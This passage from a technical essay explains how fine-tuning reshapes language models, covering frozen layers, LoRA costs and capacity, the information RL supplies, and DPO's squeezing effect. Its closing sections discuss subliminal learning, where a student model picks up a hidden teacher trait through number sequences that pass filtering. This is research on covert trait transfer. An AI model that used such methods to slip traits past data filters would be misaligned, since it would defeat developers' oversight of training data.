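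Touchent and de la Clergerie provide a better-controlled case, though with a small model that reads text in both directions. They adapted a 22-layer French model to biomedical text by first training it to predict the next token, then returning to its usual task of filling in hidden words. This raised the average score on eight tasks by 2.8 points compared with training on hidden words throughout. Freezing layers 0–7 during the next-token phase removed the benefit, while freezing layers 8–14 preserved it, so this kind of adaptation to a new field required changes to the early layers.

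### What frozen layers can keep a model from learning

Frozen layers can limit what the layers above them learn to do. Suppose the frozen layers turn each prompt into two numbers, and prompts A and B both become (1, 0). The later layers receive the same input for both prompts and must produce the same output, so training them cannot make the model answer "yes" to A and "no" to B. Training an earlier layer could give the two prompts different activations, and the later layers could then treat them differently.

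Now suppose that only the output matrix can change. The score for "yes" comes from multiplying each activation by its own weight and adding the results. Training on prompt A to raise this score adds some amount δ to the first weight and nothing to the second, because A's second activation is zero. The score for A rises by δ, and so does the score for B. A third prompt, C, has activations (0.8, 0.6). Its score changes by

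0.8 × δ + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8δ

even if C is about something else entirely. (A later section gives the general formula for such effects.) Late training therefore limits what a model can learn without confining the effect to the topic of the training data.

More training could protect C, though not B. Adding δ to the first weight and subtracting 1.33δ from the second still raises A's score by δ and leaves C's almost unchanged. But training on A alone wouldn't change the second weight, so the training data would also need to include C, or something like it, with an answer that should stay the same.

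In real transformers, the first limit is strict only if everything the trainable layers can draw on is the same for both prompts. A and B might have identical activations at the last position but different ones at earlier positions, because the prompts contain different words. If a late layer's attention is trainable, it can learn to use those earlier positions to distinguish the prompts.

Exact matches between activations are also unlikely when a layer passes on thousands of numbers. A more realistic problem is that the activations differ, but the few remaining layers can't turn the difference into the right answer. In a maths problem, for example, the frozen layers may represent every number in the question without having done the calculation, and the last few layers may not have enough steps left to do it.

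### What freezing protects

Freezing early layers saves computation. Whether it also preserves old abilities depends on where the trainable weights are, because a frozen layer's inputs can still change. Aguilar tested this with the same type of image network, freezing 70% of its units and training the rest to read digits. Accuracy on the old photographs was 57% when he cut the connections from the trainable units to the frozen ones, and 6% when he left them in place. Accuracy on the digits was about 81% in both cases.

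When only the late layers are trained, the frozen layers all come before the trained ones, so they produce exactly the same outputs as before for the same text. If a developer instead trains the early layers and freezes the late ones, the frozen layers receive new inputs and may respond badly to them. Training the early layers can teach a model more, but it can also disturb more of its old processing.

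Training only the late layers can still alter old behaviour, as prompt C shows. Zhao and colleagues go further and claim that forgetting happens mainly in the late layers. Their direct evidence is perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, on the instructions from a benchmark. Perplexity was 14.54 after training the middle layers, 14.65 after training the late layers and 14.70 after training all layers. These values differ by only about 1%, which is too little to support such a strong claim.

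Learning facts may depend less on which weights are trained. Aguilar taught Qwen3-1.7B 150 invented facts, such as the year or founder of something that doesn't exist, and used three multiple-choice benchmarks to test the abilities it already had. He froze some weights at every depth, so this experiment doesn't compare early layers with late ones.

| Weights frozen | Invented facts recalled | Lowest score on the old benchmarks |
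|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 57.7% |
| None | 98.8% | 26.3% |
| All attention weights | 99.0% | 35.6% |
| All attention weights and a random 35% of feed-forward weights | 99.4% | 42.6% |
| All attention weights and a selected 35% of feed-forward weights | 99.0% | 50.2% |

In the last row, Aguilar froze the feed-forward weights whose changes he expected to disturb the model's outputs most. Recall of the 150 facts was almost perfect in every case, but forgetting varied widely. With no weights frozen, the worst old score fell almost to 25%, the level expected from guessing. Apparently, many different sets of weights can store the facts, and the choice among them mostly affects what else the model loses. Aguilar deliberately set the step size high enough to cause a lot of forgetting, so the differences would probably be smaller with smaller steps.

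### A small change before the layers that do the work

Training only the late layers may work poorly because fine-tuning has to build new abilities in earlier layers. Alternatively, the abilities may already exist in the middle layers, but changes to the late layers come too late in the computation to use them. An experiment on looped models, which run the same stack of layers several times before answering, helps to distinguish these explanations.

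*Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) tests a small LoRA update at a single layer of Ouro-1.4B, a looped model. It measures the model's "reach", roughly how many lines of a problem the model could work through. When the update was active in every loop, its depth hardly mattered after four loops. The reach was then at least 24 with the update at either layer 6 or layer 20. After two loops, the reach was 4.2 with the late update and 7.1 with the early one.

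The results were very different when the update was active only in the last of the four loops. The model's reach was 21.6 with the update at layer 6 but only 2.6 with it at layer 20, almost the same as the unmodified model's 2.5. The late update taught the model the answer format but couldn't extend the reasoning, because the middle layers had already run for the last time.

This result depended most on whether the update came before the particular layers that carry out the reasoning. The number of layers left after the update doesn't explain it. In the larger Ouro-2.6B, an update at layer 24 still had 24 layers after it, but again came too late for the middle range. When active only in the last loop, it raised the reach from 2.6 to 4.7, while an update at layer 12 raised it to 9.6.

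In the Ouro experiment, the update at layer 6 was tiny and the layers that used it were frozen, so much of the ability was probably there already. The failure of late-layer training is therefore less of a problem for the elicitation view than it first appears, though it is a problem for the narrower idea that fine-tuning only restyles the output. Ouro has an unusual design, and the experiment doesn't show that maths training in Llama3-8B works the same way. But a small early update that existing layers can use would explain why training the first quarter of Llama3-8B worked so much better than training the last.

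## Why small updates and little data are enough

If fine-tuning mostly brings out what the model learned in pretraining, the update a task needs should shrink as pretraining improves, because there is less left to add. If fine-tuning is more training of the same kind, the compute it takes should depend on how much the model still has to learn, so a new answer format should take much less than a new language. These predictions are compatible, and the evidence mostly supports both. But fine-tuning also uses far fewer tokens than pretraining, which is a simpler explanation for much of its low compute use and fits either view.

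### What a training run costs

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, which John Schulman and the company published in 2025, derives this for a matrix W with N rows and N columns. The forward pass computes y = Wx, which takes one multiplication and one addition for each of the N² weights. The backward pass does the same amount of work twice, once to carry the error back to the layer below and once to compute the gradient for W. This gives

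operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

The formula leaves out attention's comparisons between tokens, which can be significant in long texts.

Pretraining an 8-billion-weight model on 36 trillion tokens takes about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Full fine-tuning of the same model on 10 million tokens takes 4.8 × 10¹⁷, or 3.6 million times fewer. Every weight can change in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the number of tokens.

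LoRA reduces computation much less than it reduces the number of trained parameters. For an N by N weight matrix W, full fine-tuning uses three multiply-adds per weight for each token, or 3N² in total. LoRA skips the one that computes the gradient for W but adds 6Nr for its two thin matrices of rank r, so the total is 2N² + 6Nr. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and rank 8, this is 67% of the computation of full fine-tuning.

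Training only the last quarter of the layers takes about half as much computation as training all of them. The forward pass still runs through the whole network, but the backward pass covers only the last quarter, so training averages 1 + 2 × ¼ = 1.5 multiply-adds per weight instead of 3. Training only the first quarter takes about three quarters as much computation as training all the layers, because the error has to pass back through all the frozen layers above. LoRA's memory saving is larger, because full fine-tuning has to store a gradient and running averages for every weight. Full fine-tuning usually needs about ten times as many chips as generating text with the same model.

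### How much information the data supplies

These calculations explain why training on 10 million tokens takes little compute, but not why 10 million tokens should be enough. Thinking Machines Lab addressed this by comparing the amount of information in the training data with the amount that fits in the adapter, the small set of added weights that LoRA trains.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the information in the training data grows with the number of tokens. Language models typically have a loss of around one bit per token, so memorising 10 million answer tokens would take at most about 10 million bits, and learning the task behind them should take less.

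RL supplies far less information per token. For one answer, the basic update is

update = S × advantage

where S is the gradient of the answer's log-probability. S doesn't depend on the reward, so the update can only carry information about what the reward favours through the advantage, which is a single number. If the reward is simply right or wrong and the model succeeds with probability p, an answer supplies at most

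H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is one bit when p is 0.5, 0.08 bits when p is 0.01, and zero when the model always fails, which is the same barrier that Cai and colleagues tried to get around with worked solutions.

One of Thinking Machines Lab's RL runs used about 10,000 maths problems with 32 answers to each. At no more than one bit per answer, the run supplied at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million trained parameters. Earlier work estimated that networks can store about two bits per parameter. At that rate the adapter could hold 6 million bits, almost 19 times the most the run could supply.

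The experimental results matched this estimate. On two maths datasets, rank-1 LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning. The team used a Llama model for this test because Qwen's pretraining data improves maths performance, which makes it hard to tell what RL adds. In a larger run on harder problems with Qwen3-8B, LoRA adapters of different ranks and full fine-tuning learned at almost the same rate.

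For supervised fine-tuning, "LoRA Without Regret" compared LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning, tuning the step size separately for each. LoRA's best step size was about ten times larger. High ranks kept pace with full fine-tuning. Low ranks kept pace at first and then learned more slowly, and the lowest ranks fell behind earliest. This is consistent with Biderman and colleagues' finding that LoRA learns less than full fine-tuning, since their largest datasets had about 20 billion tokens.

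Baseten (2025), a company that runs AI models for other businesses, compared different ranks on writing clinical notes. Ranks 1 and 4 began to do worse than full fine-tuning at 30,000 examples, while rank 8 and above did not. The examples had about 1,000 output tokens each, or roughly 30 million bits in total at one bit per token. In a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, ranks 1, 4 and 8 would have room for about 6, 24 and 48 million bits, so the estimate correctly puts the limit between ranks 4 and 8. Some of this agreement may be luck, because a model doesn't have to memorise every note to learn how to write them.

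An adapter's performance depends on its placement as well as its capacity. Adapters on the attention matrices alone did clearly worse than adapters on the feed-forward matrices, even though they had slightly more trained parameters (250 million against 240 million). More capacity can also hurt. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports that RL with LoRA worked about equally well across low ranks but collapsed abruptly at high ones, and that larger batches didn't fix it. A high-rank adapter can represent anything a low-rank one can, so the collapse must come from how training uses the extra capacity.

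### Reinforcement learning with thirteen parameters

If an RL run supplies so little information, even a rank-1 adapter may be much larger than necessary. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested this with a method they call TinyLoRA:

W' = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe the two strongest singular directions of the pretrained matrix, and each P is a fixed 2 by 2 matrix of random numbers. Training changes only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on. Many matrices can share these numbers, so changing one can alter matrices throughout the network.

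RL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K from 76% to 91% by training just 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. With 120 numbers, it reached 95%. SFT reached only 83% and 84% with updates of the same sizes. The smallest update, a single number, raised a Qwen model's score by about five points, to about 82%.

The 15-point gain from training 13 parameters is probably overstated. Elsewhere the paper reports that the untrained model scored 88.2% on the same test, which would make the gain less than four points. The gap between the two baselines suggests that scores depend heavily on the prompt or the required answer format, and much of what the model learned from RL may have been how to handle these.

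The results on harder problems are more convincing. Training just 13 parameters raised the average score across six maths benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%. Full fine-tuning raised it to 55.2%, so the tiny update achieved about two thirds of the gain. This comparison is also imperfect, because Morris and colleagues took the scores for the untrained and fully fine-tuned models from an earlier study.

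Llama models needed larger updates than Qwen models. They barely improved with fewer than five trained numbers and reached 85% on GSM8K with about 500. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. They also think that the knowledge was already in the weights and that RL may mainly have trained the models to write longer answers, which is known to help with maths.

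Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 208 bits, but finding them took about 90,000 graded answers. The final update is small because most of that feedback was redundant or noisy. The method works within the two strongest directions of each matrix, although Zhu and colleagues found that ordinary RL tends to avoid the strongest directions. RL can evidently work without following its usual pattern of weight changes.

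A small update can also help explain why a modest dataset is enough. With 208 bits there are 2²⁰⁸ possible updates. A standard result in statistics says that, with 95% confidence, none of them will do better on n random training problems than on new problems of the same kind by more than

√((208·ln 2 + ln 20) / 2n)

For GSM8K's 7,500 training problems, the formula gives about 10 percentage points. For a rank-1 adapter with 3 million 16-bit numbers, it gives far more than 100 points, which guarantees nothing, although such adapters often generalise well in practice. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to derive more refined bounds of this kind. The simple formula assumes that the training problems were not in the pretraining data, which is doubtful for Qwen.

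### What an adapter can store

The estimate of two bits per parameter came from networks in which all the weights were trained. An adapter might store less because it has to act through frozen weights. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured how much adapters store by training them on random sequences of 64 tokens. Each token was drawn from a set of 2,048, so a sequence contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and knowledge of language could not help to predict it. If a sequence could be encoded in only 300 bits using the trained model, the model had memorised the other 404.

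These are the results for a small model with 2.2 million weights:

| What they trained | Trained numbers | Bits stored per trained number |
|---|---|---|
| Every weight | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 16 | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| LoRA on feed-forward matrices, rank 5 | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| LoRA on attention matrices, rank 8 | 37,000 | 2.03 |
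| LoRA on all matrices, rank 1 | 12,000 | 2.39 |

A feed-forward adapter stored about 50% more information per trained parameter than an attention adapter of nearly the same size. The gap was larger on Qwen2.5-0.5B, at 2.27 bits per parameter for feed-forward adapters and 0.53 for attention adapters, though the attention adapters there were sensitive to the step size. All these adapters covered every layer, so the kind of matrix an adapter modifies can matter more than a moderate difference in parameter count.

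Tan and colleagues used the same adapter for SFT and RL on three-digit addition. Both methods raised accuracy from 77% to about 95%, but SFT stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples and RL about 57. The adapter had 2.2 million trained parameters, so memorising examples took up a tiny fraction of its capacity in both cases.

The difference was much larger for answers the model couldn't guess. The team planted random two-digit codes in another training set, and the model stored 92% of their information with SFT but none with RL. For a code that appeared 64 times, the model generated 1,536 answers during RL, and at most ten were right. With so few right answers to reward, RL is a very poor way to teach new facts, whatever the size of the adapter.

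### What pretraining contributes

Tan and colleagues found that a pretrained network has no more room for new information than a random one. An adapter on a network with random weights at first stored only 0.71 bits per trained number, because the network couldn't give any token a high probability. When they added one trainable number to scale the output scores, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per trained number, slightly more than the 2.96 on a pretrained network with the same addition. Pretraining must therefore make fine-tuning easier in some way other than providing storage.

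The most likely explanation is that pretraining provides useful features, which are patterns in the activations that already distinguish one kind of input from another. A small change in the weights can then increase a feature's effect on the output. Suppose 4,096 activations feed into a token's score, and each is 1 or −1. If fine-tuning moves each of the 4,096 weights by 0.001 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 4.1. This multiplies the token's odds by about 60, which would raise a probability of 2% to 55%. If each weight instead moved up or down by 0.001 at random, the score would typically change by only 0.064.

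The gradient gives the right directions for changing the weights, but a small update produces useful behaviour only if the activations already differ between prompts where a token belongs and prompts where it doesn't. In a random network, training would have to build that distinction first. As with refusals, changing one early token can alter the whole answer, for instance by starting a step-by-step solution.

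*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) found direct signs of such reweighting in models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights that learned to play noughts and crosses through RL. Training neither added nor removed information about the game's concepts in the activations, but it changed which features dominated in the middle layers. The experiment covered only one simple game and could have missed reasoning that develops only while the model writes its answer.

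Older evidence shows that the starting point matters more generally. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked how few numbers one has to train to get most of the benefit of fine-tuning. They wrote the weights as

θ = θ₀ + Mz

where θ₀ is the pretrained weights, z is a short list of trained numbers, and M is a fixed random matrix that spreads them over the whole network. The intrinsic dimension is the shortest z that reaches 90% of the score of full fine-tuning. For RoBERTa-Large, a model with hundreds of millions of weights, it was 207 on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. For the smaller and less thoroughly pretrained BERT-Base it was 1,608.

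Guessing gets at least half the answers right on a yes-or-no test, so reaching 90% of the full score is easier than it sounds. The change in intrinsic dimension during pretraining is more informative. Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a RoBERTa model from scratch and found that the intrinsic dimension of six tasks kept falling, as the elicitation view predicts, although pretraining never included those tasks. Larger models also tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions, and Morris and colleagues later found the same trend for RL on Qwen2.5 models.

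How the training examples present a task can also matter. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) links better step-by-step solutions to a lower intrinsic dimension on school maths, with the questions and final answers unchanged.

A strong teacher can reduce the number of examples further. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a rank-32 adapter trained to imitate an RL model's token probabilities on just 100 problems matched that model's accuracy on two maths benchmarks. This held for four pairs of base and RL models. But the teacher's probabilities carry much more information than 100 right-or-wrong rewards, and producing the teacher still required RL. The result shows only that RL's improvement is easy to pass on once RL has produced it.

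### When fine-tuning is expensive

Fine-tuning takes much more data and compute when a model has to learn a large new body of knowledge. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes adapting a model to Indian languages. The main phase of continued pretraining used 974 billion tokens, almost 100,000 times as many as the 10-million-token example above, and took about 25,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip). SFT took another 17,000 GPU-hours, and the final RL run took 763.

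RL can take a lot of compute for a different reason. Each answer supplies at most about one bit of information, but the model has to generate the whole answer and then train on it. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, and training on it takes six. An 8-billion-weight model therefore needs 3.2 × 10¹⁴ operations to get that one bit from a 5,000-token answer, nearly 7,000 times as many as it needs to train on a single SFT token. The bits from RL are more useful because they concern only whether the answer was good, but they are slow to collect.

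In *Glasseek* (2026), a recipe for training a 9-billion-weight search agent, SFT took about 240 GPU-hours and RL took 1,536. The RL run produced only 12,800 answers, an average of about seven minutes of GPU time per answer.

The problem gets worse as tasks get longer. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from the AI code editor company Cursor, notes that an attempt at a coding task can span hundreds of thousands of tokens, so one mistaken tool call barely affects the final reward. Cursor therefore also inserts a short hint at the point of the mistake, records the model's token probabilities with the hint, and trains the model to give those probabilities without it. This provides many bits per attempt, so the one-bit limit applies only to RL that learns from a single final reward.

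Post-training's share of computing has grown quickly at some developers. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training out of a total of 2.788 million, or about 0.2%. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) puts the post-training computing budget at more than 10% of the pretraining budget. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* describes a model whose post-training, after a 20-fold increase in RL, used more computing than the pretraining of its base model. Lambert (2026), in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*, says that post-training went in 18 months from "a fairly lightweight process" to the main driver of progress.

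Not every developer uses this much compute. In *EngGPT2* (2026), post-training took about 4,000 of 250,000 GPU-hours, or 1.6%. Its share of the arithmetic was only about 0.6%, because chips are idle much of the time when a model generates text. The compute for one run also excludes the search for good settings. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues tried four step sizes for SFT, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, for a total of almost 37,000 GPU-hours.

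The best share of computing for RL may keep rising as models get larger. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted a formula to many small training runs and estimated that RL should get about 20% of the total computing for a model with 50 million weights and 28% for one with 680 million. Those models are far smaller than commercial ones, and a range of splits did almost equally well.

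Developers may be spending heavily on RL because it is a slow and noisy way to make existing abilities reliable, so high spending doesn't by itself favour the continued-learning view. Cursor's report that Composer 1.5 improved most on challenging tasks is compatible with either view.

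## How training on one prompt changes answers to others

Training on one prompt is likely to change the answers to others, because all prompts share most or all of the model's weights. If fine-tuning mostly brings out what pretraining taught, these changes should occur mainly where the base model already processes the prompts in similar ways. If fine-tuning is more training of the same kind as pretraining, new data should also be able to link previously unconnected behaviours. For a single small update, a short formula gives the approximate size of the effect on other answers.

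### The effect of one small step

Let A be a prompt together with an answer, and let g_A be the gradient of log p(A), the log-probability that the model gives that answer. One step of gradient descent on A, with step size η, changes the weights by

Δθ = η · g_A

Now take a second prompt and answer, B. Its gradient g_B lists how fast log p(B) rises with each weight. For a small update, the change in log p(B) is each weight's change times its entry in g_B, added up over all the weights:

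Δ log p(B) ≈ g_B · Δθ = η (g_B · g_A)

Here g_B · g_A is the inner product of the two gradients. Suppose a model has two weights, the trained answer has gradient (3, 4), and the step size is 0.01:

| Answer | Gradient | Inner product with (3, 4) | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | (3, 4) | 9 + 16 = 25 | 0.25 |
| Related | (4, 3) | 12 + 12 = 24 | 0.24 |
| Unrelated | (4, −3) | 12 − 12 = 0 | 0 |

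The step multiplies the probability of the trained answer by about 1.28 and that of the related answer by 1.27, although the related answer wasn't in the training data. The log-probability of an answer with gradient (−4, −3) would fall by 0.24. "Related" here means only that the gradients point in similar directions. Prompts on the same topic often have similar gradients, but the formula doesn't require a shared topic.

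The rule also explains the example in the section on late layers, where training on prompt A raised the score for prompt C. When only the output matrix can change, the gradient of a token's score is the prompt's activations, and the activations of A and C overlapped.

The inner product is unlikely to be exactly zero in a real model, because it sums billions of terms, one per weight, and the positive and negative terms would have to cancel perfectly. Two random directions in a space of seven billion dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.00001. An effect that small makes no difference in one step, but it can matter if thousands of steps push the same way.

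The rule is an approximation that fails for large steps. If the trained answer already had a probability of 0.8, raising its log-probability by 0.25 would give a probability of 1.03, which is impossible. Over many steps, the gradients change as the weights move, so the inner products at the start may not match later ones.

Adam and similar optimisers also change the result because they rescale each weight's gradient. Adam's first step moves every weight by roughly the same amount, so the update in the example becomes about (0.01, 0.01) instead of (0.03, 0.04). The trained and related answers then both gain 0.07, and the unrelated answer gains 0.01. The general form, g_B · Δθ, still works for any small update from any optimiser.

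### Where the probability goes

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, split the effect of a step into three factors. For a single token, and in slightly different notation, the change in the log-probabilities on another prompt is

Δ log p ≈ −η · N · K · G

G is the error on the training example, the model's predicted probabilities minus the target. It shrinks as the model learns the answer. K measures how much the gradients of every token's score overlap between the two prompts. N converts changes in scores into changes in log-probability. Because the probabilities must add up to one, the change in a token's log-probability depends on how its score moves relative to the others.

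To apply this over a whole training run, Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of one example on others stays fairly stable. They checked this on handwritten digits and on language models. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) notes that, in theory, K stays nearly constant for very wide networks trained with small step sizes. Ordinary fine-tuning may not meet those conditions.

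In a network that classifies handwritten digits, training on a 4 also raises the probability of "4" for images of a 9, because the network represents the two similarly. Ren and Sutherland looked for the same pattern in six language models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples and repeatedly measured the probability of answers other than a prompt's training answer.

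The training answer became steadily more likely. Paraphrases of it became slightly more likely at first and then less likely, while random strings of words became less likely from the start. The proposed explanation is that training raises the probability of similar answers through K, but also lowers the probability of all other answers, including these, because the training answer takes up more of the total. As G shrinks, the upward effect weakens and the downward effect outweighs it.

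However, the probability of answers to other training questions kept rising, even in response to the wrong question, because training also raised it directly for the right one. A fine-tuned model might therefore answer one question with part of the answer to another, which could explain some of the false statements that SFT encourages.

The pull and push can account for almost any curve after the fact, so these results are only moderate support for the theory. It makes a more surprising prediction about DPO, which lowers the probability of rejected answers. Suppose the next token has four possible values, and training lowers the log-probability of the rejected one by a gradient step of size 1 on the scores:

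| Token | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable | 90% | 95.7% |
| Preferred | 6% | 2.8% |
| Another | 3% | 1.3% |
| Rejected | 1% | 0.2% |

The step raises every other token's score in proportion to its current probability, by 0.90 for the most probable token but only 0.06 for the preferred one. Most of the probability therefore goes to a token that the training did not target, and the preferred token loses more than half of its probability. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is worst when the rejected answer was already unlikely. DPO also pushes the preferred answer's probability up, but that may not be enough to offset the loss.

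In their experiments, the preferred and rejected answers both became less likely over eight passes through the DPO data, while the log-probability of the model's top choices, measured token by token along the preferred answer, rose from −113 to −63. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports the same pattern in Pythia-410M, where the preferred answers lost 11.90 log units, the rejected answers lost 26.35, and the top choice gained 5.85.

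If the theory is right, making rejected answers more likely before DPO should help. Ren and Sutherland tried this by including them in SFT. ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's answers to an ordinary model's 47% of the time before DPO and 69% after four passes. With Claude as judge, the figures were 47% and 60%. This is better evidence than the curves, because we wouldn't expect training on worse answers to improve a model if squeezing didn't matter.

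### Learning a preference from numbers

Training can also spread a trait through data that has no visible connection to it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a "student" model takes on a trait of a "teacher" model by training on teacher outputs unrelated to that trait.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure. The teacher gets a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, saying that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. It then continues lists of random three-digit numbers. The researchers discard any output that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers. They fine-tune the student on the rest, without the cat prompt, and ask it questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

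The size of the effect depends heavily on how the student is fine-tuned. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as both teacher and student, with 25,800 number sequences. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time after full fine-tuning and 87% of the time after training with a rank-1 LoRA adapter. Both figures come from the step size that produced the strongest preference, so they show the largest effect found rather than a typical one.

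Feng and colleagues found that full fine-tuning on 500,000 sequences transferred the hidden preference strongly, although Nief and colleagues had concluded that subliminal learning depended on LoRA and on an intermediate rank. Feng and colleagues traced the apparent advantage of intermediate ranks to the use of one step size for every rank. At higher ranks, repeating 10,000 sequences up to 40 times did not have the same effect as using more sequences, which suggests that variety in the data matters more than the number of updates. They think that low rank and varied data both favour a simple change that fits all the sequences over memorising each one, and that this simple change also transfers the hidden preference.

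The effect of training can also depend on the system prompt. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, the original model chose the wolf 8.9% of the time. A student trained on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves chose it 50.4% of the time with the default system prompt used in training, but only 12.9% with an empty one. The student's preference had become tied partly to the default prompt, which appeared in every training example.

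### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about the first training step, which Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate. The teacher and student start from the same weights. Training then moves the teacher's weights by Δ_T, which changes its outputs on the unrelated data by about JΔ_T. The matrix J contains the rates at which those outputs change with each weight. A gradient step that moves the student's outputs towards the teacher's changes the student's weights in the direction

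Δ_S ∝ JᵀJΔ_T

Its inner product with the teacher's change is

Δ_T · JᵀJΔ_T = ‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's first step never points away from the teacher's change. If the teacher's change was one small gradient step towards the trait, the first-order rule implies that the student's step strengthens the trait or leaves it unchanged, whatever the data is about.

Suppose there are two weights and the unrelated output is their sum, so J = (1, 1). If acquiring the trait changed the teacher's weights by (0.3, 0.1), the teacher's output rose by 0.4. The student's step is then proportional to (0.4, 0.4), whose inner product with the teacher's change is 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.16.

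The result is a square because J appears twice, first to turn the teacher's weight change into outputs and then to turn those outputs into a weight change for the student. If the models start from different weights, they generally have different Js, and the product can be zero or negative. If their starting weights are close, their Js are nearly the same, so the result should hold approximately. This fits the experiments, in which transfer through numbers is strong between copies of one model and weak at best between different models.

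The guarantee has limits even with a shared start. If the unrelated outputs contain no information about the trait, JΔ_T is zero and nothing transfers. Zhang and Chen trained teachers to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothes, then trained students to copy only the teachers' outputs for handwritten digits. Students that were convolutional networks, a common design for images, picked up almost none of the confusion. Students with a small, simpler network confused the two at about 41% of the teacher's rate. In other tests, transfer also weakened when the teacher had moved too far from the shared start.

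The theorem also doesn't directly cover the number experiments above. A teacher prompted to love cats has the same weights as the untrained student, so Δ_T is zero. Cloud and colleagues also got transfer from fine-tuned teachers, but the prompted case needs a separate explanation.

### A weak effect over many steps

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, followed the effect beyond the first step in a network with ten outputs for the digits and three with no assigned meaning. They trained a teacher network to read digits using only the first ten outputs. A student with the same random starting weights then learned to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of pure noise. Although its training included no digits, the student classified 55% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

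At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the gradient for copying the meaningless outputs with the gradient for reading digits. The inner product was positive on 78% of steps, but the average cosine was only 0.0075. They then repeated the training and, whenever the inner product was positive, removed the part of the update that pointed towards better digit reading. Accuracy fell to 10%, while the student learned to copy the meaningless outputs just as well. A tiny overlap can therefore have a large effect if it keeps recurring. The effect appeared even though they used Adam, whereas the simple rule assumes plain gradient descent.

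In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) add that the digit outputs and the meaningless outputs have separate final weights, so the influence has to pass through the layers they share. Their proof that the effect can't be harmful also assumes a single step.

This student had no pretraining, so the training could not have brought out a hidden ability to read digits. That favours the continued-learning view, at least as a claim about what gradient descent can do. The evidence on preferences in language models seems to fit elicitation better.

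### What passes between language models

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains how a prompted teacher can pass on a trait without any change to the teacher's weights. On average, the cat prompt shifts the teacher's activations in one direction. This shift works like a steering vector, which is a vector that researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour. It affects both the numbers the teacher writes and its opinions about animals. When the student learns to imitate the numbers, it learns a similar shift and therefore picks up the teacher's preference.

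To test this, they removed the vector from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, but kept the cat prompt. Students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the preference. Cancelling the shift in a trained student removed more than half of the effect, so the vector evidently explains much of it but not all.

They also tried 16 animals. The stronger the preference they could produce by adding an animal's vector to the untrained model, the more strongly students tended to acquire it. For four animals the vector had no effect, and students didn't acquire those preferences at all. This suggests that the numbers mostly activate something the model had already learned in pretraining. But *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which subliminal learning also passed on newly learned abilities, such as predicting the outputs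 of a random network, so existing preferences can't fully explain it.

Blank and colleagues also reported that transfer needed an optimiser such as Adam. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) achieved transfer with plain gradient descent and with full fine-tuning by adding a specially trained steering vector to the teacher instead of prompting it. Feng and colleagues later did the same with an ordinary prompted teacher, once they had enough varied data.

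A student may acquire something less specific than a preference. In Amjith and colleagues' study, the original model named a cat in 8% of answers about an animal it loved. Training on numbers from a cat-loving teacher raised the share to 42%, and training on numbers from a teacher prompted to hate cats raised it to 39%. These students seem to have learned mainly to mention cats. The result differed for the colour crimson, which students of a crimson-loving teacher named as their favourite 65% of the time and students of a crimson-hating teacher only 3%.

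### Traits that filtering doesn't remove

Developers often train one model on another's answers, so they want to be able to delete examples of an unwanted trait before SFT. Two posts from June 2026 examine this filtering for Google's Gemini models.

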